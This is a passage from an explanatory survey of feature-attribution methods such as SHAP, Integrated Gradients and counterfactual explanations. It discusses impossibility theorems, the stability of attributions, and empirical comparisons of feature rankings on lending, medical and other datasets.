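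The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation* in 2023. Huang and Marques-Silva disclose this in the paper and recommend that people read the public reviews. The calculations are easy to check, so the dispute is mainly about how much they matter.

### A value function based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues don't want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the value function, and replace the average output with a test of whether the fixed features guarantee the prediction:

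$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every input with the same values on } S \text{ has the same prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the lending example, knowing that the applicant is new guarantees her score, while knowing only her record doesn't. So $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are 1, and $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(\{2\})$ are 0. Adding $x_1$ raises the value by 1 in both orders, and adding $x_2$ never raises it, so the corrected scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. On the decision tree, the corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0, whatever numbers the classes have.

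These scores are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Once a set of fixed features guarantees the class, fixing more can't undo the guarantee, so each added feature contributes 0 or 1, and there are no negative contributions to cancel positive ones. An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so it always contributes 0. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and adding it to the rest of that set completes the guarantee, so its score is positive.

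For the applicant with all four features in the original lending rule, the corrected scores are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. These equal the class-based Shapley values with an all-zero counterfactual. They match because lacking a feature never helps an applicant under that rule, so a set of features guarantees approval exactly when it is enough for approval with all the others missing.

After this repair, the scores no longer show direction or how likely a change is. A feature gets no credit for keeping the class the same in 99.9% of cases, because only a guarantee counts. If the only minimal sufficient set has 20 features, each of them gets 1/20. Ignatiev and colleagues' neural networks had minimal sufficient sets of about 20 features on average, so corrected scores for such models might hardly distinguish between features.

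The same weakness appears with a linear score. If every feature has a non-zero weight and can take any value, changing any one of them can flip the class, so the class is guaranteed only when all of them are fixed. All the features therefore get the same corrected score, no matter how much their weights differ.

### Computing the corrected scores

No one has yet found a fast way to calculate the corrected scores exactly. Even testing a single set of features can be hard. In the talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) sorted models by how hard it is to find one minimal sufficient set. The task takes polynomial time for decision trees, is usually practical for random forests and boosted trees, and is practical only in some cases for neural networks.

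Shapley estimates require many such tests. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore introduces nuSHAP, a program that checks guarantees against a sample of inputs instead of the whole model. A set passes if every sampled input that matches the applicant on those features also has her class. Each test takes time proportional to the number of sampled inputs times the number of features. The program adds the features in many random orders and records how often each one completes a guarantee.

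Marques-Silva gives a sample of seven inputs with four features to show how this works. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), in class 1, and four of the other inputs are in class 0:

| Input in class 0 | Features that differ from (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

The minimal flipping sets in this sample are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$, so the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. The corrected scores are 2/3 for $x_1$, 1/6 each for $x_2$ and $x_4$, and 0 for $x_3$. But the sample doesn't contain (0, 1, 1, 1), so it doesn't show whether changing $x_1$ alone would flip the class. If it would, fixing $x_2$ and $x_4$ would not guarantee the class.

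Detailed data can make this problem worse. If nobody else in the sample earns exactly £30,127, the applicant's income is enough to guarantee her class in the sample, even if one more pound would flip it. Marques-Silva and colleagues let users count similar values as matches, which helps, but the scores then depend on what counts as similar.

They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using 50 inputs from each tabular dataset and 20 digit images. Both programs used the same samples. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top feature in each ranking, then the top two, and so on up to the top five, with each comparison counting half as much as the one before. The table shows some of the average overlaps when SHAP's features are ranked by the size of their scores, along with the average overlap between two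 random rankings.

| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Mux6 (a logical rule) | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Adult (incomes) | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Spambase (emails) | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Coil2000 (insurance) | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| DNA | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Digits | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings, and Létoffé and colleagues repeat this in 2026 with the same results. That is true of the digits, but not of iris or mux6, and the average overlap is higher than chance on all ten tables. They are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1, but identical rankings score only 0.97 when the comparison stops at five features, or 0.94 on iris, which has four. The highest overlaps were exactly 0.97 on mux6 and 0.94 on iris, so the rankings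 were probably identical on some inputs.

The low overlaps show that the two value functions often rank features differently, but not which ranking is more useful, because Marques-Silva and colleagues treat nuSHAP's ranking as the correct one.

On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281. SHAP was faster on the smallest datasets, taking less than a tenth of a second on iris compared with 1.5 seconds for nuSHAP. But nuSHAP reused the inputs that SHAP had generated, and its times may not include running the model on them.

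### Limiting the size of the change

The corrected scores, like the minimal sets they are based on, don't account for how much a feature's value has to change to flip the class, so they don't show whether a small change would be enough.

Explanations with a distance limit address this. They require the guarantee to hold only for inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the applicant. Yacine Izza and colleagues developed these distance-restricted explanations in 2024, and Marques-Silva and colleagues cite their work as progress on explaining complex models. A set $S$ now passes the test if

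$$F(x') = F(x) \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S \text{ and } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the same as requiring the joint flip distance of all features outside $S$ to be greater than $\varepsilon$, so attacks can disprove such a guarantee and verification methods can prove one.

We can add the same limit to the corrected value function. Take the linear score $2x_1 + x_2 + b$ and an input that scores 0.3 above the threshold, where SHAP ranked $x_2$ first and flip distance ranked $x_1$ first. Suppose each feature may change by at most $\varepsilon$.

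| $\varepsilon$ | Minimal flipping sets | Corrected score of $x_1$ | Corrected score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | $\{1,2\}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.20 | $\{1\}$ | 1 | 0 |
| 0.35 | $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, no allowed change flips the class, so both features are irrelevant. At 0.12, flipping the class requires changing both features. At 0.20, changing $x_1$ is enough and $x_2$ adds nothing. At 0.35, changing either feature alone can flip the class. The corrected scores match the flip-distance ranking only when $\varepsilon$ is between the two flip distances, 0.15 and 0.3. Choosing $\varepsilon$ also requires choosing units for the features, as using flip distance does.

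## Can an attribution predict what a small change will do?

Suppose a refused applicant learns that her income has a SHAP value of −0.15 and wants to know whether a small pay rise would get her the loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that she can't work this out from the attribution without knowing more about the model. Their theorem applies at any input and to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a condition called linearity. SHAP satisfies both, and so does Integrated Gradients if the score is smooth enough.

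### One feature, four models

If a model has only one feature, completeness determines the attribution. The feature gets the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline average:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X')\bigr].$$

In an invented example, an applicant earns £30,000 and needs a score above 0.5. The baseline is two customers, who earn £20,000 and £50,000. The table gives the scores of four possible models at five incomes, and each model's score follows a straight line between neighbouring incomes.

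| Model | £20,000 | £28,000 | £30,000 | £32,000 | £50,000 | Attribution | Can a rise of up to £2,000 flip the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.15 | yes |
| B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 | −0.15 | no |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | +0.10 | yes |
| D | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.10 | no |

Her income has the same attribution under models A and B, but to be approved she needs to earn just over £31,000 under A and just over £34,250 under B. Models A and C are identical between £28,000 and £32,000, yet their attributions have opposite signs because they give different scores to a customer earning £50,000. Applying SHAP to the class doesn't distinguish A from B either. Both models refuse the customer earning £20,000 and approve the one earning £50,000, so the attribution is −1/2 in each case.

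Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, gives the same four attributions as SHAP does for the score. Like Aumann-SHAP with ever smaller steps, it adds up each feature's effect on the score along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

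With one feature this is just $f(x) - f(x')$, and averaging it over the two baseline customers gives −0.15 or +0.10.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. She is considering two ways the score might behave near her income. It might stay below the threshold for every change up to £2,000, as in model B, or cross it, as in model A. She looks at the attribution $\phi$ and answers "it crosses" with probability $h(\phi)$. Her specificity is the chance that she is right when the score stays below, and her sensitivity is the chance that she is right when it crosses. Both are worst cases:

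$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl(1 - h(\phi_f)\bigr), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi_f).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains every possible model that behaves in the first way near her income, $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains every one that behaves in the second way, and $\phi_f$ is the attribution under model $f$. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

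She could do just as well without looking at the attribution. If she always answers "it stays below", her specificity is 1 and her sensitivity is 0. If she tosses a coin, her sensitivity and specificity are both 1/2.

Linearity concerns scores that are sums of separate functions, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. It requires feature $i$ to get the attribution it would get if $f_i$ were the whole model. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

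1. The feature can take values beyond the range of small changes, and some of the baseline lies out there. In the example, the small changes run from £28,000 to £32,000, and both baseline customers are outside that range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain the functions that behave in the chosen way near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, can represent any function made of straight pieces.

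The proof generalises the four models. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution $\phi$, we can keep that behaviour and tilt one of the straight pieces outside the range until the baseline average equals $f(x) - \phi$. This is always possible because part of the baseline lies under one of those pieces. If there are more features, we give the others no effect on the score, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

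So there is a model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and a model in $\mathcal{F}_1$ that both give her income an attribution of, say, zero. She answers "it crosses" with probability $h(0)$ for both, so her specificity is at most $1 - h(0)$ and her sensitivity is at most $h(0)$. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

A bank might promise that its score never falls as income rises. This would rule out models C and D, but not A or B, so she still wouldn't know whether £2,000 was enough.

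### Gradients and direct checks

The gradient does separate A from B. At £30,000 the score rises by 0.05 per £1,000 in model A and not at all in model B, and the gradient there doesn't depend on the scores of people on £50,000. Bilodeau and colleagues state that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can have a specificity and sensitivity of 1. But in their proof they choose the size of the change after fixing the model, while in the proposition they claim that one size works for all differentiable models. No such size exists, because a smooth score can be flat at £30,000 and climb steeply from £30,001.

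The gradient is more reliable if she also knows how fast it can change. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, its prediction for a change of size $\delta$ is wrong by at most $\beta\delta^2/2$. Suppose her score is 0.45 and the gradient is 0.02 per £1,000, changing by at most 0.002 for each further £1,000. A rise of £2,000 should add 0.04 to her score, with an error of at most 0.004. Her score can't exceed 0.494, so the class won't flip.

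The bank can also just run the model. There are 4,001 whole-pound incomes from £28,000 to £32,000, and scoring all of them gives an exact answer. For cases with too many values to try, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random sampling works if the score can't change faster than a known rate $L$. To find out whether a feature can move the score by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, they evaluate the model at $n$ random points. The specificity is 1 and the sensitivity is

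$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, a sensitivity above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 evaluations.

### Experiments on trained networks

The theorem allows for any model in the class, including unusual ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone, and three image datasets of handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, in 20 steps.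 For images, they did this with a sample of ten pixels.

They asked whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output varied an unusual amount as the feature changed. They predicted the answer to the first question by checking whether the feature's attribution was above a cut-off, and to the second by checking the attribution's absolute value instead. They tried 40 cut-offs and compared the true and false positive rates. Neither question is about class flips, though a feature that barely changes the score is unlikely to cause one.

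SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular tasks, three local methods did much better: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random points near the input. On images, every method was close to chance. Results were similar when the range was changed from 10% to other values between 1% and 50%. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because those networks were simpler. For images, they had to approximate SHAP by blanking out groups of pixels, so the image experiments are a weak test of its single-pixel attributions.

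The test for direction probably explains part of SHAP's poor result. For a linear score, SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the feature's deviation from the baseline average. Someone with a below-average income therefore gets a negative value for income, even though earning more would raise her score. If incomes are spread evenly around the average, the sign of the SHAP value is right only half the time. Dividing the value by the deviation would recover the weight exactly.

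The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. It generally did worse when the baseline was each feature's average than when it was each feature's minimum. No one's value is below the minimum, so with that baseline the attribution's sign is always right for a linear score. The experiments are therefore good evidence against treating the sign of a SHAP value as advice, as some earlier applications did, but weaker evidence that SHAP values contain no information about direction. For lending, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) also found that SHAP and LIME can highlight misleading features.

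Bilodeau and colleagues also give a theoretical result for average models rather than the worst one. The score is $ax^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed and at least 2, $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input is $x = 1$. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the baseline average of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1. But their calculation drops a term and is correct only if the baseline average of $x$ is zero. With $n = 2$ and a baseline split between 0.8 and −0.8, the signs differ 31% of the time. With a single baseline input at 0.9, which also meets their condition, the signs differ only about 1% of the time because the baseline is so close to the input.

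### When attributions are informative

A user who knows that the score is nearly linear can learn a lot from an attribution. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study methods that are complete and linear and give nothing to features without an effect. For a smooth score and a single baseline input $x'$, they prove that

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i),$$

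with an error that is at most proportional to the score's largest curvature, if the attribution itself doesn't react too sharply to changes in the model. Dividing the attribution by the deviation then gives roughly the slope. The applicant in the example earns £5,000 less than the baseline average, so an attribution of −0.15 suggests a slope of 0.03 per £1,000 and a flip after about £1,667. That would be right for a linear score. It is too high for model A, where she needs £1,000, and much too low for model B, where she needs £4,250. The attribution doesn't show how curved the score is, so she would have to learn that some other way.

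Another solution is to bring the baseline closer, because the theorem doesn't apply if the whole baseline lies within the range of small changes. *VARSHAP* cites Bilodeau and colleagues' result as its reason for dividing up the variance around the input instead. In the example, a variance calculated between £28,000 and £32,000 would be zero for model B and positive for model A. The variance would show that income matters under A, but not in which direction.

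Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what the user already knows. They start with all the models in a class that give the applicant her actual score, then keep only those that also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random labels. Even though any reduction counts, many explanations produce none.

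| Explanation | Not informative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable scores in general | scores whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | differentiable scores in general | scores that can't change faster than a fixed rate |

The result for SHAP is perhaps the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's output far from the input. But an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on inputs that share at least one feature value with her. A deep enough tree can assign almost any scores to other people and still produce the same SHAP values for her. Limiting the tree's depth prevents this.

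Like attributions, counterfactuals found by an ordinary search don't rule out the possibility that a smaller change would flip the class. A proven flip distance is more useful because it shows that no smaller change can.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes adding the missing information to the explanation. In one of its examples, a doctor looks at a chart of SHAP values for age from a model of heart disease. Raising her patient's age in the model lowers the predicted risk, because the SHAP values of other features also change. She might expect the opposite from the chart, where older patients among those similar to hers have higher values. The proposed card shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the model is rerun with a different age for each of 50 similar patients. If these are far apart, the doctor knows not to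 read the effect of age from the SHAP values.

The card for a counterfactual gives the range of changes over which the counterfactual stays valid. An applicant for a German loan learns that saving 100 marks will work as long as she doesn't open a current account, but that changing jobs or having more dependants might alter the decision.

SHAP values can rule out a flip if they are stable throughout a region. By completeness, the difference between two people's scores equals the sum of the differences between their SHAP values. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.12 below the loan threshold, the model has four features, and no feature's SHAP value varies by more than 0.02 from hers within the region. Her score can rise by at most 0.08, so no change within the region gets her the loan. But anyone who can guarantee that bound for every input in the region could probably have checked the scores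 directly.

Attributions for trained models can still be informative about changes much larger than those in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, such as removing a feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested SHAP on features inside a language model, using 100 sentences. SHAP values for the individual sentence predicted which way removing a feature would move the output better than averaged values did. They weren't better at ranking features by importance once the comparison was limited to features active in the sentence.

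### When two different changes would work

Even someone who knows the model completely may be unable to design an attribution that always gives useful advice and never changes abruptly. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever the user can make a change that gets the result they want, it points towards such a change. Only its direction matters, not its length. They also want the attribution to vary continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical advice. They prove that, for any limit on the size of the change, some continuous score has no attribution with both properties.

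Their running example is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. To reduce the example to one dimension, let $b$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. Suppose the website accepts the picture if $b$ is at least 1 or at most −1, and the user can change $b$ by up to 1.2.

| Original picture | Changes that work | Attribution |
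|---|---|---|
| $b$ between −1 and −0.2 | darkening the background | must be negative |
| $b$ from −0.2 to 0.2 | darkening or lightening | must not be zero |
| $b$ between 0.2 and 1 | lightening the background | must be positive |

A continuous attribution can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero. It would have to reach zero somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2, where zero isn't allowed because the user could get the picture accepted. If the user could change $b$ by only 0.9, the conflict would disappear, because neither raising nor lowering $b$ would work between −0.1 and 0.1, so the attribution could be zero there.

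The same problem can arise in lending. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a high enough income or large enough savings, and each applicant can change only one of the two. Some applicants are close enough to qualify only through income, some only through savings, and some through either. Somewhere among those who could qualify through either, the advice about which one to change has to switch abruptly from one to the other.

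The nearest counterfactual always points to a useful change if one is within reach, but it changes abruptly where two counterfactuals are equally near. SmoothGrad's attribution varies continuously but can miss a useful change. For the score $x^2$, the attribution is $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, even though a move in either direction would raise the score.

Integrated Gradients can also point the wrong way when only one direction is useful. For the score $e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, its attribution is negative everywhere except at 0. Far to the right of 0, moving further right lowers the score, but the negative attribution points left. The mistake comes from treating a contribution as a direction, not from any jump in the score.

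Fokkema and colleagues also ran the methods on profile pictures. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel a very small negative value, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. Changing all the pixels by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these attributions would have helped the user.

They consider several ways round the theorem:

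- **Accept some jumps.** For ordinary classification, the points where the nearest counterfactual jumps have zero total area. But many people could be close to such a point, and each of them has a near neighbour with very different advice.
- **Use simpler models.** If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, there is always exactly one nearest counterfactual, and it varies continuously. Linear scores satisfy this, but adding a single squared term can be enough to break it.
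- **Describe the input differently.** In the profile picture example, "increase the contrast" is good advice for everyone, whether the background starts out lighter or darker.
- **Give several attributions.** A user with $b = 0$ would learn that both darkening and lightening work. The list still changes at −0.2, where lightening becomes possible, but darkening stays on it. This requires a definition of continuity for sets, and Fokkema and colleagues offer the idea only as a preliminary one.

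If none of these is possible, they would give up continuity, because someone who asks how to change a decision needs advice that works. An attribution that is the same for everyone is perfectly stable, but it gives no one information about their own case.

### Other kinds of stability

An explanation can also change when the input stays the same. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes stability under small changes to the input, changes to the model and changes to the explanation method's settings. It describes an early study in which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were considerably less stable under small input changes than gradient-based methods. In another study, researchers trained a model so that two almost identical applicants got very different counterfactuals,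 because the search for each ended at a different nearby solution.

SHAP values don't always vary continuously with the input. For the version of SHAP that respects correlations between features, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) guarantees continuity only if the model is smooth and the data's conditional averages also vary smoothly. Tree models aren't smooth, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives two reasons its attributions change with the input. The network's response may change, or the method may divide the same response differently because the gradients have changed. Removing the first kind of instability would hide a real change in the network's response.

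Retraining can also change an attribution. When features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no method can then rank every feature, match whichever model the bank trained, and also give the same ranking after retraining. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable in 68%. It recommends averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 models and reporting ties. Averaging suits a bank that wants to know which features matter in its data, but an applicant needs to know about the particular model that refused her.

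*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability in terms of the class instead of the attribution. It keeps the features that an explanation highlights, hides the rest, and restores up to $r$ hidden features at random. The stability rate is the probability that the class stays the same. One minus this rate is a flip frequency, the probability that restoring features changes the class.

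## How much do the rankings differ on real data?

Mothilal and colleagues made the first broad comparison of attribution and counterfactual rankings in 2021. They trained classifiers on the Adult income data, the German Credit data and loans from LendingClub, which matched borrowers with investors. Adult and LendingClub had eight features each after processing, and German Credit had 20. For 200 test inputs from each dataset, they ranked the features by LIME, by SHAP, and by how often two counterfactual methods (DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues) changed them.

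### Flipping the class with a top-ranked feature

To see whether highly ranked features could flip the class, they let the counterfactual methods change only one of LIME's or SHAP's top three features at a time. On German Credit, none of these features had a success rate above 50%, and the rate was often below 30%. When the methods could change only the 17 features outside the top three, they almost always succeeded. The results on Adult were similar but less extreme.

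The test puts the top features at a disadvantage. Changing seventeen features allows far more combinations than changing one, and for some inputs no single feature can flip the class. Mothilal and colleagues didn't test the lower-ranked features one at a time, so the results don't show that LIME and SHAP ranked a better feature too low. They also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per input and measured the share that the methods found. A feature with two values offers only one alternative, so it can't score above 1/8 when eight are requested.

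Changing a higher-ranked feature generally flipped the class more often. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult, which was usually education. But holding a top feature fixed rarely prevented a flip. On Adult and German Credit, the methods still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals.

LendingClub was different because one feature, the loan's grade, dominated. The company gives each loan one of seven grades based on the borrower's credit score and other factors, and the grade is closely related to repayment. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. All four methods treated the grade as important, so their scores correlated well. Still, holding the grade fixed cut DiCE's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, so changing other features could usually flip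 the class.

### Disagreement between counterfactual methods

Mothilal and colleagues also averaged each feature's importance over the 200 inputs and correlated these averages between methods. On German Credit, DiCE's correlation with LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 however many counterfactuals DiCE generated, and could be negative when it generated many. For 98% of the inputs, DiCE's top two features were the applicant's number of existing loans at the bank and number of dependents. LIME ranked these 13th and 18th.

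DiCE's ranking hardly varies among 200 people, which probably reflects how DiCE searches as well as how the model works. Wachter and colleagues' method ranked the credit amount first, while LIME ranked it 16th. Even so, the Wachter method's scores agreed better with those of LIME and SHAP than with DiCE's. DiCE and the Wachter method both look for class flips in the same model, so the difference between scores and flips can't explain all of the disagreement.

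The rankings differ partly because DiCE favors counterfactuals that differ from one another. If a higher income would get an applicant the loan, DiCE may change income in its first counterfactual and other features in later ones. The more counterfactuals it generates, the more often it changes features that LIME and SHAP rank low. Mothilal and colleagues report that their results held under other DiCE settings, but the method from Wachter's group, which does not favor varied counterfactuals, agreed better with the attributions.

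The SHAP results also depend on an unusual baseline, a single input with every feature set to its median. The researchers chose it to save time, but it means that any feature at its median gets a SHAP value of zero.

This probably had a large effect in their fourth experiment, on a neural network that predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. Of its 222 features, 200 recorded whether the patient had a particular complaint. Each complaint is absent in most patients, so its median is "no", and SHAP gives zero to every complaint a patient doesn't have. SHAP's scores for many of the complaints were close to zero, while LIME's varied much more. The correlation between the two methods was almost zero, although they had largely agreed on the smaller datasets.

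In the hospital data, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third feature was a nurse's rating of the case's urgency, which DiCE often ranked in its top ten. On average, LIME also ranked demographic features, such as race and gender, lower than DiCE did. Someone using only LIME to check the model for discrimination might have concluded that these features hardly mattered.

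Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, compared LIME and SHAP with two class-flip counts that didn't use a counterfactual generator. Their data came from a database of more than 200 drilled oil and gas prospects, which experts had scored from 1 to 5 on various seismic signs. For the first count, they varied one feature at a time and recorded how often the predicted class flipped. For the second, they copied a feature's value from one prospect into prospects in the other class and recorded how many switched. In some cases, LIME and SHAP ordered the features differently from either count, so generators are not the only source of disagreement.

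### Changing one choice at a time

The methods in these comparisons differed in several ways at once, including the output they explained and the changes they considered. In 2023, Albini and colleagues separated some of these differences. They trained XGBoost models on Adult, on a 20-feature version of the LendingClub data, and on HELOC, which has 23 features about credit lines secured on people's homes. For 1,000 inputs, they calculated several rankings, changing one choice at a time.

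They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.89 means the rankings agree on about 95% of pairs, and one of 0.03 means about 52%, which is hardly better than chance.

| Choice that changed | Correlation between the rankings before and after |
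|---|---|
| SHAP explains the class instead of the score | 0.89 |
| The same, with unnecessary changes removed from the counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Counts of changes share one point per counterfactual | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| SHAP uses counterfactuals without unnecessary changes | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Counts use counterfactuals without unnecessary changes | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Replacing the score with the class changed the rankings little. Albini and colleagues estimated the class-based values from samples, so some of that difference may be sampling error. Removing unnecessary changes affected the rankings far more, especially those based on counts, which give unnecessary changes full credit.

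When every change is necessary, the class-based Shapley values equal the normalised counts of changed features, by Albini's theorem. The correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 in the second row is therefore also the correlation between SHAP applied to the score and those counts, when both use the same sparse counterfactuals. Much of the disagreement on real data seems to come from which inputs the methods compare with the applicant, and much less from the difference between scores and classes.

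This conclusion may not extend to ordinary SHAP. Both versions in the experiment used counterfactuals as the baseline, so they compared the applicant only with people in the other class. An ordinary baseline also includes people in the applicant's own class. Differences from these people can change the score without changing the class, so replacing the score with the class might alter the ranking more.

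The researchers also judged the rankings by four measures of quality, including how often changing only the top features produced a counterfactual. The SHAP versions performed about equally well on most measures, while the counts varied substantially. The rankings agreed more about the top three features than about the top ten, so comparing whole rankings may exaggerate the disagreement that users would notice.

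### Comparisons with the other class

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, trained linear classifiers on three medical datasets. For each patient, they changed one feature at a time to other values from the data, kept the altered inputs that were still close to the original, and ranked the features by how often the class flipped. They compared this ranking with SHAP's, taking SHAP's baseline from nearby inputs in the patient's own class, the opposite class, or a mixture of the two.

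| Dataset | Features | SHAP, same-class baseline | SHAP, opposite-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Cervical cancer | 24 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The numbers are Kendall correlations with the flip ranking. SHAP matched the flip ranking better with an opposite-class baseline on every dataset, though only slightly better for cervical cancer. This is expected, since a same-class baseline divides up a difference in score between people who got the same result. The improvement also supports the idea behind CF-SHAP, which uses only inputs in the other class. The classifiers were linear, so interactions in the score can't explain the differences.

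Averaged over all the mixtures, SHAP also agreed with the flip ranking better than the DiCE counts did. The gap was small for heart disease (0.45 against 0.42) but large for cervical cancer (0.44 against 0.16) and diabetes (0.65 against 0.35). This fits poorly with Mothilal's view that counterfactual methods measure necessity while SHAP measures sufficiency. With 200 counterfactuals per patient, DiCE probably changed many features unnecessarily.

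Pawar and colleagues found similar patterns for sufficiency. But their sufficiency table seems to contain a copying error, because six of SHAP's eight figures for diabetes are identical to its figures for cervical cancer. SHAP's figures for flips are therefore more reliable.

### Different models, different rankings

The choice of model can change a SHAP ranking even when the prediction stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, from March 2026, measured this on 24 datasets with 4 to 856 features. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each dataset, using three random seeds. It compared SHAP rankings only for inputs that all five models put in the same class, which were 68% of the test inputs on average.

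Across 93,510 comparisons, the average Spearman correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. On the 20 datasets where the study also checked the top three features, the two models had different sets in 77% of comparisons.

The logistic regression was right 79% of the time on average and the tree models 82% to 83%, so their predictions must have differed on some inputs. But the comparison covers only inputs on which they agreed, which makes the result relevant to someone who has just received a decision. On Adult, the most important features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor's conclusion about sex discrimination might therefore depend on which model's SHAP values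 they looked at.

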